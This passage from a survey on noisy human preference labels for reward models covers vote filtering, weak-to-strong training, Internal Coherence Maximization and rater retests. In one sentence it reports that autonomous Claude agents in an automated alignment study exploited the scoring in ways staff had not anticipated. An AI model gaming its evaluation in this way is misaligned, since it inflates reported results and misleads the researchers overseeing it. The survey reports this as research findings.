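Xu and colleagues tested the reversal by training one chatbot with DPO on the original labels and another on the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each chatbot's answers with those of the model before preference training. The reversal raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could easily explain the gain on TL;DR but not the one on HH-RLHF. They conclude that the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled,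 which is a fair reading for the kind of quality that Claude favors.

In another experiment, they left out the human labels and had the reward model clean the language model's labels by itself. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when the procedure included human labels.

### Filtering forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from public forums. For each pair of replies to the same post, they treated the reply with more votes as the preferred one. They suspected that the votes were noisy, so they scored the replies with Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, a large reward model, and dropped pairs in which the reply with fewer votes scored higher. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered votes. The table gives these models' accuracy in percent.

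| Benchmark | Quora | Quora, filtered | StackExchange | StackExchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Filtering helped a lot with Quora and very little with StackExchange. Wang, Lin and colleagues think StackExchange's stricter moderation had already made its votes reliable. After filtering, data from the two forums produced nearly equal scores. This could be because filtering removed bad votes from Quora, or because it replaced both communities' preferences with the filter's.

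The benchmarks differ in how much they depend on people. PPE-Human consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For Quora, the gain was smallest on PPE-Human, at 2 points, compared with 16 points on RewardBench. In a second experiment, with two million StackExchange pairs, the 72-billion-parameter filter scored 63.7% on PPE-Human, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the votes the filter was meant to correct scored 63.1%. The filter was thus hardly better than the much smaller model at predicting people's choices, although it led by 91.9% to 85.9% on RewardBench. A developer who tested the filter only on RewardBench would overestimate its ability to recognize mistaken votes.

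Still, shared taste doesn't fully explain the Quora result, because accuracy rose by 5 points on PPE-Objective, whose questions have verifiable answers. Training on filtered data also did more than reproduce the filter's judgments. On RMB, where GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, the model trained on filtered StackExchange votes scored 76.9%, compared with 72.3% for the filter itself.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained models on the dropped pairs. Pairs with a margin of more than 1.6 against the vote produced a model that was right on only 15.8% of RewardBench, about as far below 50% as the models trained on kept pairs were above it. They concluded that filtering makes a model learn the filter's own patterns, and that developers should treat the apparent contradictions as "manifestations of genuine human preferences". This was a change of view for Binghai Wang, who was first author on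 both this paper and *Secrets of RLHF* Part II. The low score alone doesn't justify the change, though, because even if the votes were random, the ones dropped for disagreeing with the filter would train a model to score well below 50%.

Better evidence comes from how accuracy changed during training on the votes. Very early in training, the model correctly predicted 82% of held-out votes for the longer reply but only 57% of those for the shorter one. With more training, accuracy on votes for shorter replies kept rising, while accuracy on votes for longer ones stayed about the same. A developer who filtered with the early model would have rejected 43% of the votes for shorter replies and 18% of the votes for longer ones. Many of the rejected votes for shorter replies followed a pattern that the model later learned and applied to new pairs, so they can't all have been voter errors.

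### The model that does the filtering

A filter relies on the model's current preferences, so the model's starting point can decide which labels are kept. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this in simulated robot control. A script compared short clips of a robot's behaviour using the task's true reward, and the researchers reversed some of its choices at random. RIME keeps a label if its loss is below a moving threshold, reverses it if the loss exceeds 6.9 (meaning the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.001), and leaves out the rest.

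The threshold comes from a bound on the loss of a reversed label. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives each correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A reversed label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2, or 2.35 when ρ is 0.1. This bound holds only if the model already predicts all the correct labels, which a new reward model doesn't. Cheng and colleagues therefore warm-start the reward model by training it, before any labels arrive, to predict the exploration reward the robot gets for reaching unfamiliar states.

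The table shows average results over five runs. Walker is a walking task scored by total reward, and Button Press is scored by success rate.

| Filter | Warm start | Walker, 10% reversed | Walker, 30% reversed | Button Press, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 749 | 431 | 22% |
| No | Yes | 821 | 483 | 26% |
| Yes | No | 688 | 457 | 65% |
| Yes | Yes | 909 | 741 | 80% |

With 10% of labels reversed on Walker, the filter did not help without the warm start and may have hurt, although runs varied too much to be sure. With the warm start, it raised the score from 821 to 909. Walker had only 500 labels at this error rate and 1,000 at the higher one. Button Press had 20,000, and the filter helped there even from a random start. The starting point therefore seems to matter most when labels are scarce. The warm start also keeps the robot from losing what it learned while exploring,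 so part of its benefit is unrelated to filtering.

Language models start with much richer leanings than these robots. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024) introduces PerpCorrect, which flags a label as possibly wrong if the chosen answer has a much higher perplexity than the rejected one. Perplexity is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability. If the model had only been pretrained, this would test which answer looks more like its training text, so the method first trains the model on a small set of trusted preference labels. It then adds the training labels that look most clearly right, reverses and adds those that look most clearly wrong, and trains the model again before correcting the rest. The trusted labels keep the filter from depending on pretraining alone, but only for the kinds of preference they cover.

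A more recent method, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the pretrained representation directly. It turns each answer into a vector with a frozen pretrained model, then matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions. It penalises a match more if the two answers are far apart in meaning or if the label and the prediction differ. Because the method has to match only a set share of the data, it leaves out the labels with the highest penalties, which the paper describes as contradicting "the consensus in the representation space".

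If the frozen model barely represents whether a user is in a hurry, the ten labels for shorter answers in the earlier example would be among the first removed. Pan and colleagues prove a bound on their method's error on true preferences, but the bound covers only the examples the method keeps, so it would hold even if the method had excluded every example from a user in a hurry.

### Minority preferences counted as noise

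Some methods discount sincere minority views on purpose. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) study text-to-image models. They use "minority samples" for both annotation errors and "valid but niche preferences", including those that come from culture or personal taste. To illustrate a niche preference, they showed 25 people two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the picture that the dataset recorded as the loser, so the label matched the taste of only seven. The method aims to reduce the influence of such labels.

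Zhang and colleagues weight each preference label using two numbers calculated from several saved copies of the model. The first, c, is one minus the average probability that the copies give the recorded choice. The second, s, is the variance of their margins. The label's weight in training is 1/(1 + k₁sc), where k₁ is a positive constant. The paper calls these numbers "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither contains any information about annotators. Because the formula multiplies s by c, a label keeps nearly its full weight whenever s is close to zero, even if all the copies reject it by about the same margin. The method therefore mostly discounts labels on which the copies differ.

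Zhang and colleagues reversed labels at random to show that minority samples do harm. Reversing 20% of them lowered the average score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality, from 0.16 to 0.00. They acknowledge that real minority preferences, unlike random reversals, are not spread evenly over the data. This difference matters for nearly every test of a filter, as a small calculation shows.

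Suppose that 1,000 people each compare a detailed answer with a brief one, and 10% accidentally choose the one they like less. If everyone prefers detail, 100 labels favour brevity, and a filter that deletes them all makes no mistakes. If instead 30% prefer brevity, 340 labels favour it, of which 270 are sincere and 70 are errors by people who prefer detail. The same filter deletes all 340, so about four in five of its deletions are wrong. The remaining labels all favour detail, including 30 that are errors by people who prefer brevity, so the next reward model will treat the preference for detail as unanimous even though 30% of people don't share it.

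Experiments that flip labels artificially, like the earlier test of RE-PO, recreate the first situation. The researcher assumes the original labels are correct, so the dominant pattern in them is correct by definition.

Software for finding label errors can also give very high counts. Pan and colleagues ran one such tool, Cleanlab, on several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection based on Reddit votes. If all the flags on SHP were correct, its labels would be little better than chance. *Secrets of RLHF* Part II had used its ensemble to estimate that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were suspect. Part of the gap may come from how Pan and colleagues applied Cleanlab. The 321,600 examples it checked are about twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, which suggests that it judged each answer separately. It could then flag a good answer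 that had lost to a better one, even though the rater had made no mistake.

### Labels that are plainly wrong

Despite these problems, some human labels are wrong in a way anyone can check, and models often find them. Wang, Lin and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena in which a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. The voter chose an answer with a false proof that it does over one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). Their reward model favoured the correct answer by a margin of 2.6. Although leaving that label out of the training data overrules the voter's choice, it probably doesn't go against their values.

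Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors systematically. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks, four of which test preference judgments. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. The version used here gives the probability that a model with ability θ picks the recorded answer as

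c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the probability changes with ability, c is the floor for weak models and d is the ceiling for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to pick the recorded answer, and the question is flagged.

The method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those fitted. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The method found errors more reliably than counting how many models disagreed with the recorded answer. This result is the best evidence for filtering because the method draws on many models from different developers, whereas most filters use one model or several copies of the same one.

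GPT-5.4 classified questions as mislabelled or subjective after reading the reasoning of several strong models. Land and Bikel point out that its judgments aren't independent of the disagreement their method measures. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspect questions, but this wouldn't remove a bias shared by the whole group, and many of the models learned from overlapping text. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged questions by hand, they confirmed many errors but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked a recorded answer correct when "subjective" would have been more accurate. The questions all came from benchmarks and often had checkable answers, so the 81% can't be applied to a reward model's disagreements with raters about values.

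The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the recorded answer on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have optimized it too closely for them. Either way, a high benchmark score can come partly from matching wrong labels, and a model that scores well this way would be a poor choice for finding those labels.

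The 81% also combines two groups that need different treatment. In one flagged pair, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer recorded as preferred said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the other correctly described hierarchy and punctuality. In another pair, both answers gave the correct size of an angle, 37°, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps. The first label is an error, but the second depends on how much explanation the reader wants, and reversing it would replace one taste with another. Land and Bikel consider pairs like the second unsuitable for benchmarks but possibly usable for training, and they treat a flag as a reason for someone to review the question, not as a new label.

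## Training on the model's own judgment instead of human labels

Filters override only some human labels, but other methods give the model's own judgment more weight than the labels or use no human labels. Their developers expect future models to do work that people can't check reliably, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. Human labels on such work may be less accurate than the model's own judgment. If so, many of the labels that contradict the model are mistakes, and a strong prior is an advantage.

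### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model (the teacher) on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model (the student) on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

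(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would stay at 60% and recover none of it.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, on topics such as science, sentiment and ethics, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when trained by the smallest teacher. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students, although nothing in the training discouraged copying. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. This is consistent with the earlier point that isolated exceptions take longer to learn than shared patterns.

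### The confidence loss

To reduce copying further, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours the student's own answer. Let p be the student's probability that the first of two answers is right, which for a reward model is σ(Δ). Let q be the probability that the teacher's label gives to the same answer, and let h be the student's current choice, rounded to 1 or 0. The loss is

(1 − α) × H(q, p) + α × H(h, p),

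where H(a, p) = −a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p) is the usual loss for a prediction p when the target is a.

The term with q pulls the student towards the teacher's label, and the term with h makes the student more certain of the answer it already rates as more likely. α sets the balance between them. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student can learn the task from the teacher's labels before its own answers have much weight. Its final value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold for rounding p varies by batch so that exactly half the examples exceed it, because the benchmarks have equal numbers of each answer.

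Training on both terms is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)q + αh. Suppose the student favours "Love" (h = 1) and the teacher is certain of "The universe" (q = 0). With α = 0.75, the target is 0.75, or a margin of 1.1 in favour of "Love". If the student's margin is 2, it gives "Love" a probability of 0.88, so the pull towards the teacher's answer is 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13, compared with 0.88 under the plain loss. If the margin is only 0.5, training moves the student further from the teacher's answer.

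At this setting, a contrary label can weaken the student's preference but can't reverse it. Labels on other pairs can still reverse it by pushing p below the threshold, after which h matches the teacher's label. The confidence loss gives the student's own choice the same weight in every target. It doesn't estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, as a loss that allows for flipped labels does.

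On the language benchmarks, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, again with the smallest teacher and the largest student. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. Burns and colleagues warn that the pretraining text probably contained questions similar to the benchmarks', which may have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

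### Weaker results on reward modeling

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own comparisons of ChatGPT answers and treated the human choices as correct. Plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The confidence loss produced its large gains on the language benchmarks. The reward models benefited most from an extra round of text prediction before preference training. The student learned to predict the conversations and answers in the dataset, including the rejected answers, without seeing which ones raters had chosen. This recovered a further 10 to 20 points of the gap. Stopping training at the best moment brought the total recovered to 30–40%, but a developer can find that moment only by checking against the correct labels.

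Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modeling lagged behind. The student may have had less relevant knowledge from pretraining to draw on. Pretraining may help a model judge whether an answer about chemistry is right, but without labels the model can't infer how OpenAI's raters weighed brevity against detail.

Later work did much better on one dataset of chat preferences. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, reports that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine autonomous agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 97%. Anthropic's technical report adds that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways staff had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tested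 a production model.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, remove the teacher as well. In their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the developer supplies unlabelled examples and a short description of the task, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The method looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

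U = 50P − I,

where P is the labels' mutual predictability and I is the number of contradictions among them. (The developer can lower the 50 to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.)

The pretrained model assigns a probability to each example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model recognizes. If the model assigns 95% probability to "true" for an example, the label "true" adds −0.05 to the sum and "false" adds −3.0. An isolated exception therefore lowers P sharply, even if a person would have had a good reason for it.

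Counting contradictions rules out labels that are predictable but useless. The labels "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without this rule, the search on Alpaca, a collection of user requests with pairs of answers, nearly always ended with the same label on every example.

Trying every combination of labels for thousands of examples is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

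1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical link to those already labelled, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try each consistent way of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines during the search.

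The search repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels. The only human judgment in the process is in the task description and the rule about contradictions, and everything else comes from the prior.

### Where ICM beat human labels

The case for ICM is strongest on tasks that people do badly. Wen and colleagues tested how well people and models could tell which of two blog posts was written by a man. The people they recruited were right about 60% of the time. A Llama 70B model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, as was the same model trained on the true answers.

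On Alpaca, the same base model reached 68.0% accuracy when trained on ICM's labels and 65.5% when trained on human labels. Each pair in the human training data was labeled by one crowd worker, whereas the test counted the majority label of four people as correct. The 2.5-point lead is about 23 of the 933 test pairs, so its size is uncertain.

The comparison also favors ICM because the test is a majority vote. Single labels include mistakes and sincere minority choices, and training on either can lower a model's score on that test. A pretrained model's estimate of what people in general find helpful should predict a majority well. The result doesn't show how ICM would compare with training on several labels per pair, or how well it would serve the people who were outvoted.

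Another test showed that a model learns more easily from labels that agree with its prior. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and reversed some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The model did substantially better with ICM's labels than with the randomly altered ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM suited to long texts to build a reward model from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. This version trains copies of the model on part of the data and uses them to relabel the rest. When two labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is more confident about. They labelled 5,000 pairs by which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", then trained one assistant against this reward model and another against one built from production-quality human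 labels.

On average, the two assistants' answers scored about the same. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the one trained with them did better on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues think the human labels were probably of higher quality on those more clear-cut tasks. A reward model built from Claude 4 Opus scored the answers, and it may share some of the assistants' leanings.

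A direct test of the two reward models was less favourable to ICM. Human labels on the same number of pairs gave higher average accuracy on RewardBench. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. But when only 512 human labels were used, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did better, by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

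### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one, always the preferred one, mentioned the word "sun". They asked Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's labels matched this person's preference no more often than random guessing.

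The rule is very simple, and labels that followed it would be easy to predict from one another. The same is true of labels that always favoured the poem without the sun, or the poem with the better rhymes. ICM chooses among such patterns by what the pretrained model associates with a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun. When pretraining opposes a preference, ICM should do worse than chance. If most people in some group put the universe above love and the base model leans the other way, ICM would probably label their choices backwards.

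Eliciting a concept therefore differs from learning a preference. A model can learn shared concepts, such as correct arithmetic or what most people call helpful, from millions of texts, and a brief description may then be enough to elicit them. But if a preference belongs to one person or group, and pretraining gives no reason to expect it, the model has to learn it from those people's labels or from an explicit description, just as mentioning the sun in the instructions would have made the task trivial.

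Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, put this dependence on the prior in mathematical terms. They study a close relative of ICM that adds a penalty for incoherent labels to ordinary training on N human labels. The penalty depends on the number of bits needed to describe a full set of labels, given what the model expects. If B is the number of bits for the true labels, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy is at least

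1 − √[(4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

Suppose there are 1,000 true labels. If the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, B is 152. If it gives each one a probability of 0.5, B is 1,000, and the same guarantee requires about 6.5 times as many human labels. The sun rule lies between these cases. The model would predict the first few labels poorly, but once it could predict the pattern, the rest would add very little to B. A small number of human labels would therefore probably be enough, but ICM uses none.

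Qiu and colleagues recommend a pretrained model as the prior because it is the closest available approximation to whatever process generates the true labels. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for one person's taste in poems. They also caution that improving a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and that their argument for using coherence without any labels depends on a conjecture.

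### When the model answers a different question

A method that relies on salient concepts may also pick the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task itself. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

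Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. But every method that used no labels for the task was about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. They warn that this failure can go unnoticed because people use these methods when they have no reliable labels to check the results against.

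Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) add in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that simple methods of this kind may fail where a common human belief is wrong, because the belief may be more salient to the model than the truth. This also matters for moral judgments, to which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, partly because conflicting moral frameworks make it hard to agree on correct labels. But ICM returns a single set of labels, so where the frameworks conflict, the model's prior determines which one the labels follow.

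### Reward models on unfamiliar datasets

Staying close to the prior can also help a reward model judge answers unlike those it trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the teacher-and-student experiment with six preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher on half of the labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger student on the teacher's labels. They tested the student on new pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind.

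Their remedy for poor transfer, representation anchoring (ANCHOR), keeps a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. Both copies read each answer, and the loss includes a penalty of

λ × (average squared difference between their internal representations),

where the average covers every token of the answer and every number in the network's final layer. The student can still change how it scores answers, but changing how it represents them has a cost. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models that learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

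| Training | Llama: HelpSteer3 | Llama: Anthropic Helpful | Llama: UltraFeedback | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: Anthropic Helpful | Qwen: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Student, plain loss | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
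| Large model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |

With the plain loss, the Llama student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by almost seven points and also improved it on HelpSteer3. Across six datasets and both model families, ANCHOR did better than the plain loss in 18 of 24 transfers to another dataset, tied in one and did worse in five. The average gain was about one point, both on the training dataset and on the others. The confidence loss did not consistently help these reward models. On the training dataset, it beat the plain loss in half of the twelve cases.

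Simpler ways of staying near the starting point helped less than ANCHOR overall. In the Llama runs on HelpSteer3, stopping early or using a narrower LoRA correction gave part of ANCHOR's improvement. Penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, where the student beat its teacher by 9.0 points instead of 7.9, but worse on Anthropic Helpful, where it beat its teacher by 4.2 points instead of 8.2.

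Le and colleagues generally got the best accuracy with the weakest anchor they tried (λ = 0.0001, the smallest of three values), so an even weaker one might work better still. They confirmed that students trained with the anchor still change their representations, but less than students trained without it. The Llama students started from an instruction-tuned model, so their anchor reflected instruction tuning as well as pretraining.

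The clearest failure came when the Qwen student moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. With ANCHOR, its accuracy was 56.8%, below both its small teacher and the student trained with the plain loss. No value of λ or choice of layer fixed this. The large Qwen model also scored below the small teacher on Anthropic Helpful when trained on HelpSteer3's labels, so the teacher's mistakes don't fully explain the failure.

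Across all the transfers, even a large model trained on the source dataset's labels scored an average of 5.2 points below one trained on the target dataset's labels. Training on the teacher's labels widened the gap by another 1.2 points for the plain student, but by only 0.2 with ANCHOR. The 5.2 points may partly reflect differences in what the datasets reward. For example, HelpSteer3 records the choices of several human annotators per pair, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Staying close to the starting model protected the student from most of its teacher's errors, but provided no information about what a different set of judges would prefer.

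## Separating careless labels from real disagreement

A reward model's margin is poor evidence that a label contradicting it is careless. The model's accuracy is also a poor indicator of careless labels. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Developers can get better evidence from the raters by asking the same person again, asking several people, including questions with known answers, collecting reasons, and looking for patterns by group or topic.

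### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 100 raters judge two pairs of answers. One pair consists of two similar greetings, the other of a long recipe and a short one. The raters split 60/40 on both pairs. A week later, the same people judge both pairs again and split 60/40 on each. The table shows what individual raters did.

| | Greetings | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more popular answer twice | 36 | 60 |
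| Chose the less popular answer twice | 16 | 40 |
| Switched | 48 | 0 |

For the greetings, a rater's first choice doesn't predict their second. For the recipes, 60 people firmly prefer one answer and 40 firmly prefer the other. Each week's labels have the same 60–40 split for both pairs, so training a reward model on either week's labels with the Bradley–Terry loss would pull both margins towards 0.41.

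A retest also gives an estimate of the flip rate ε that doesn't depend on any model's margin. Suppose raters keep the same preferences and each label has an independent probability ε of being reversed. A rater then switches when exactly one of the two labels is reversed, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). The greetings have a switching rate of 0.48, so ε is 0.4, assuming it is below one half. At that rate, a 60/40 split would be expected if everyone preferred the more popular greeting, and all 40 contrary labels would be slips. The raters might instead have only a slight lean rather than a settled preference. Either way, the 40 labels don't come from a group that prefers the other greeting. For the recipes, ε is zero, so all 40 contrary labels are sincere.

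*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" but only 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers left the slight preferences out of their model's training data. The formula gives a flip rate of about 0.20 overall, 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. These are rough figures from ten people, some of whom may have changed their minds or switched to "about the same".

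Even with a flip rate of 0.20, most of the disagreement in a 60/40 split would be sincere. Two thirds of the raters would prefer the more popular answer, and of the 40 contrary labels out of 100, about 27 would be sincere and 13 would be slips.

Studies of other judgments also suggest that differences between people are partly stable. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), raters' scores correlated at 0.79 with their own scores from five months earlier, and at 0.67 with other raters' scores. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people judge how similar two responses were, then repeated some pairs in reverse order, which also exposes raters who favour one side of the screen. Raters were highly consistent with themselves but agreed only modestly with each other.

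A retest can't detect a mistake that a rater makes both times. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as tiredness. Only the last changes when the same person repeats the same item. The paper also allows the true answer to differ between people, in which case a stable tendency may be a preference rather than an error.

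### Labels with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues make the strongest case for discounting some contrary labels. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for cases where one person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases they found as non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who have no opinion on the matter.

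They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four more cases suggested confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

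The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude is close to true by definition. Better evidence of frequency comes from 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM, where the same person rated both exchanges in a pair. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of the comparisons between equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

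Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and interpreting constructed preferences with caution. Their argument is sound where the evidence comes from repeated judgments. Keeping a random score doesn't protect a minority, since nobody holds the view it appears to express. A rater's inconsistency also counts equally against labels that agree with the reward model and labels that contradict it. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so the consistency test doesn't single out an obvious group. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies either, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

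Removing whole raters is harder to justify than discounting individual labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. But someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so the measure may be biased towards strict raters, and the filter could remove people who sincerely see less harm. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

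### What raters disagree about

Few preference datasets have the same person label a pair of answers twice, but some have several people label it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight or ties. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

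| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
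| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The last category covers false statements and broken output that some raters miss or consider unimportant. A stray click doesn't change either text, so this method can't detect it. Most pairs differ in length, and a slip on one of them would look like a disagreement about length. The table is good evidence that people have reasons to disagree, but it can't show how many of the labels were slips, which would require retesting the same raters.

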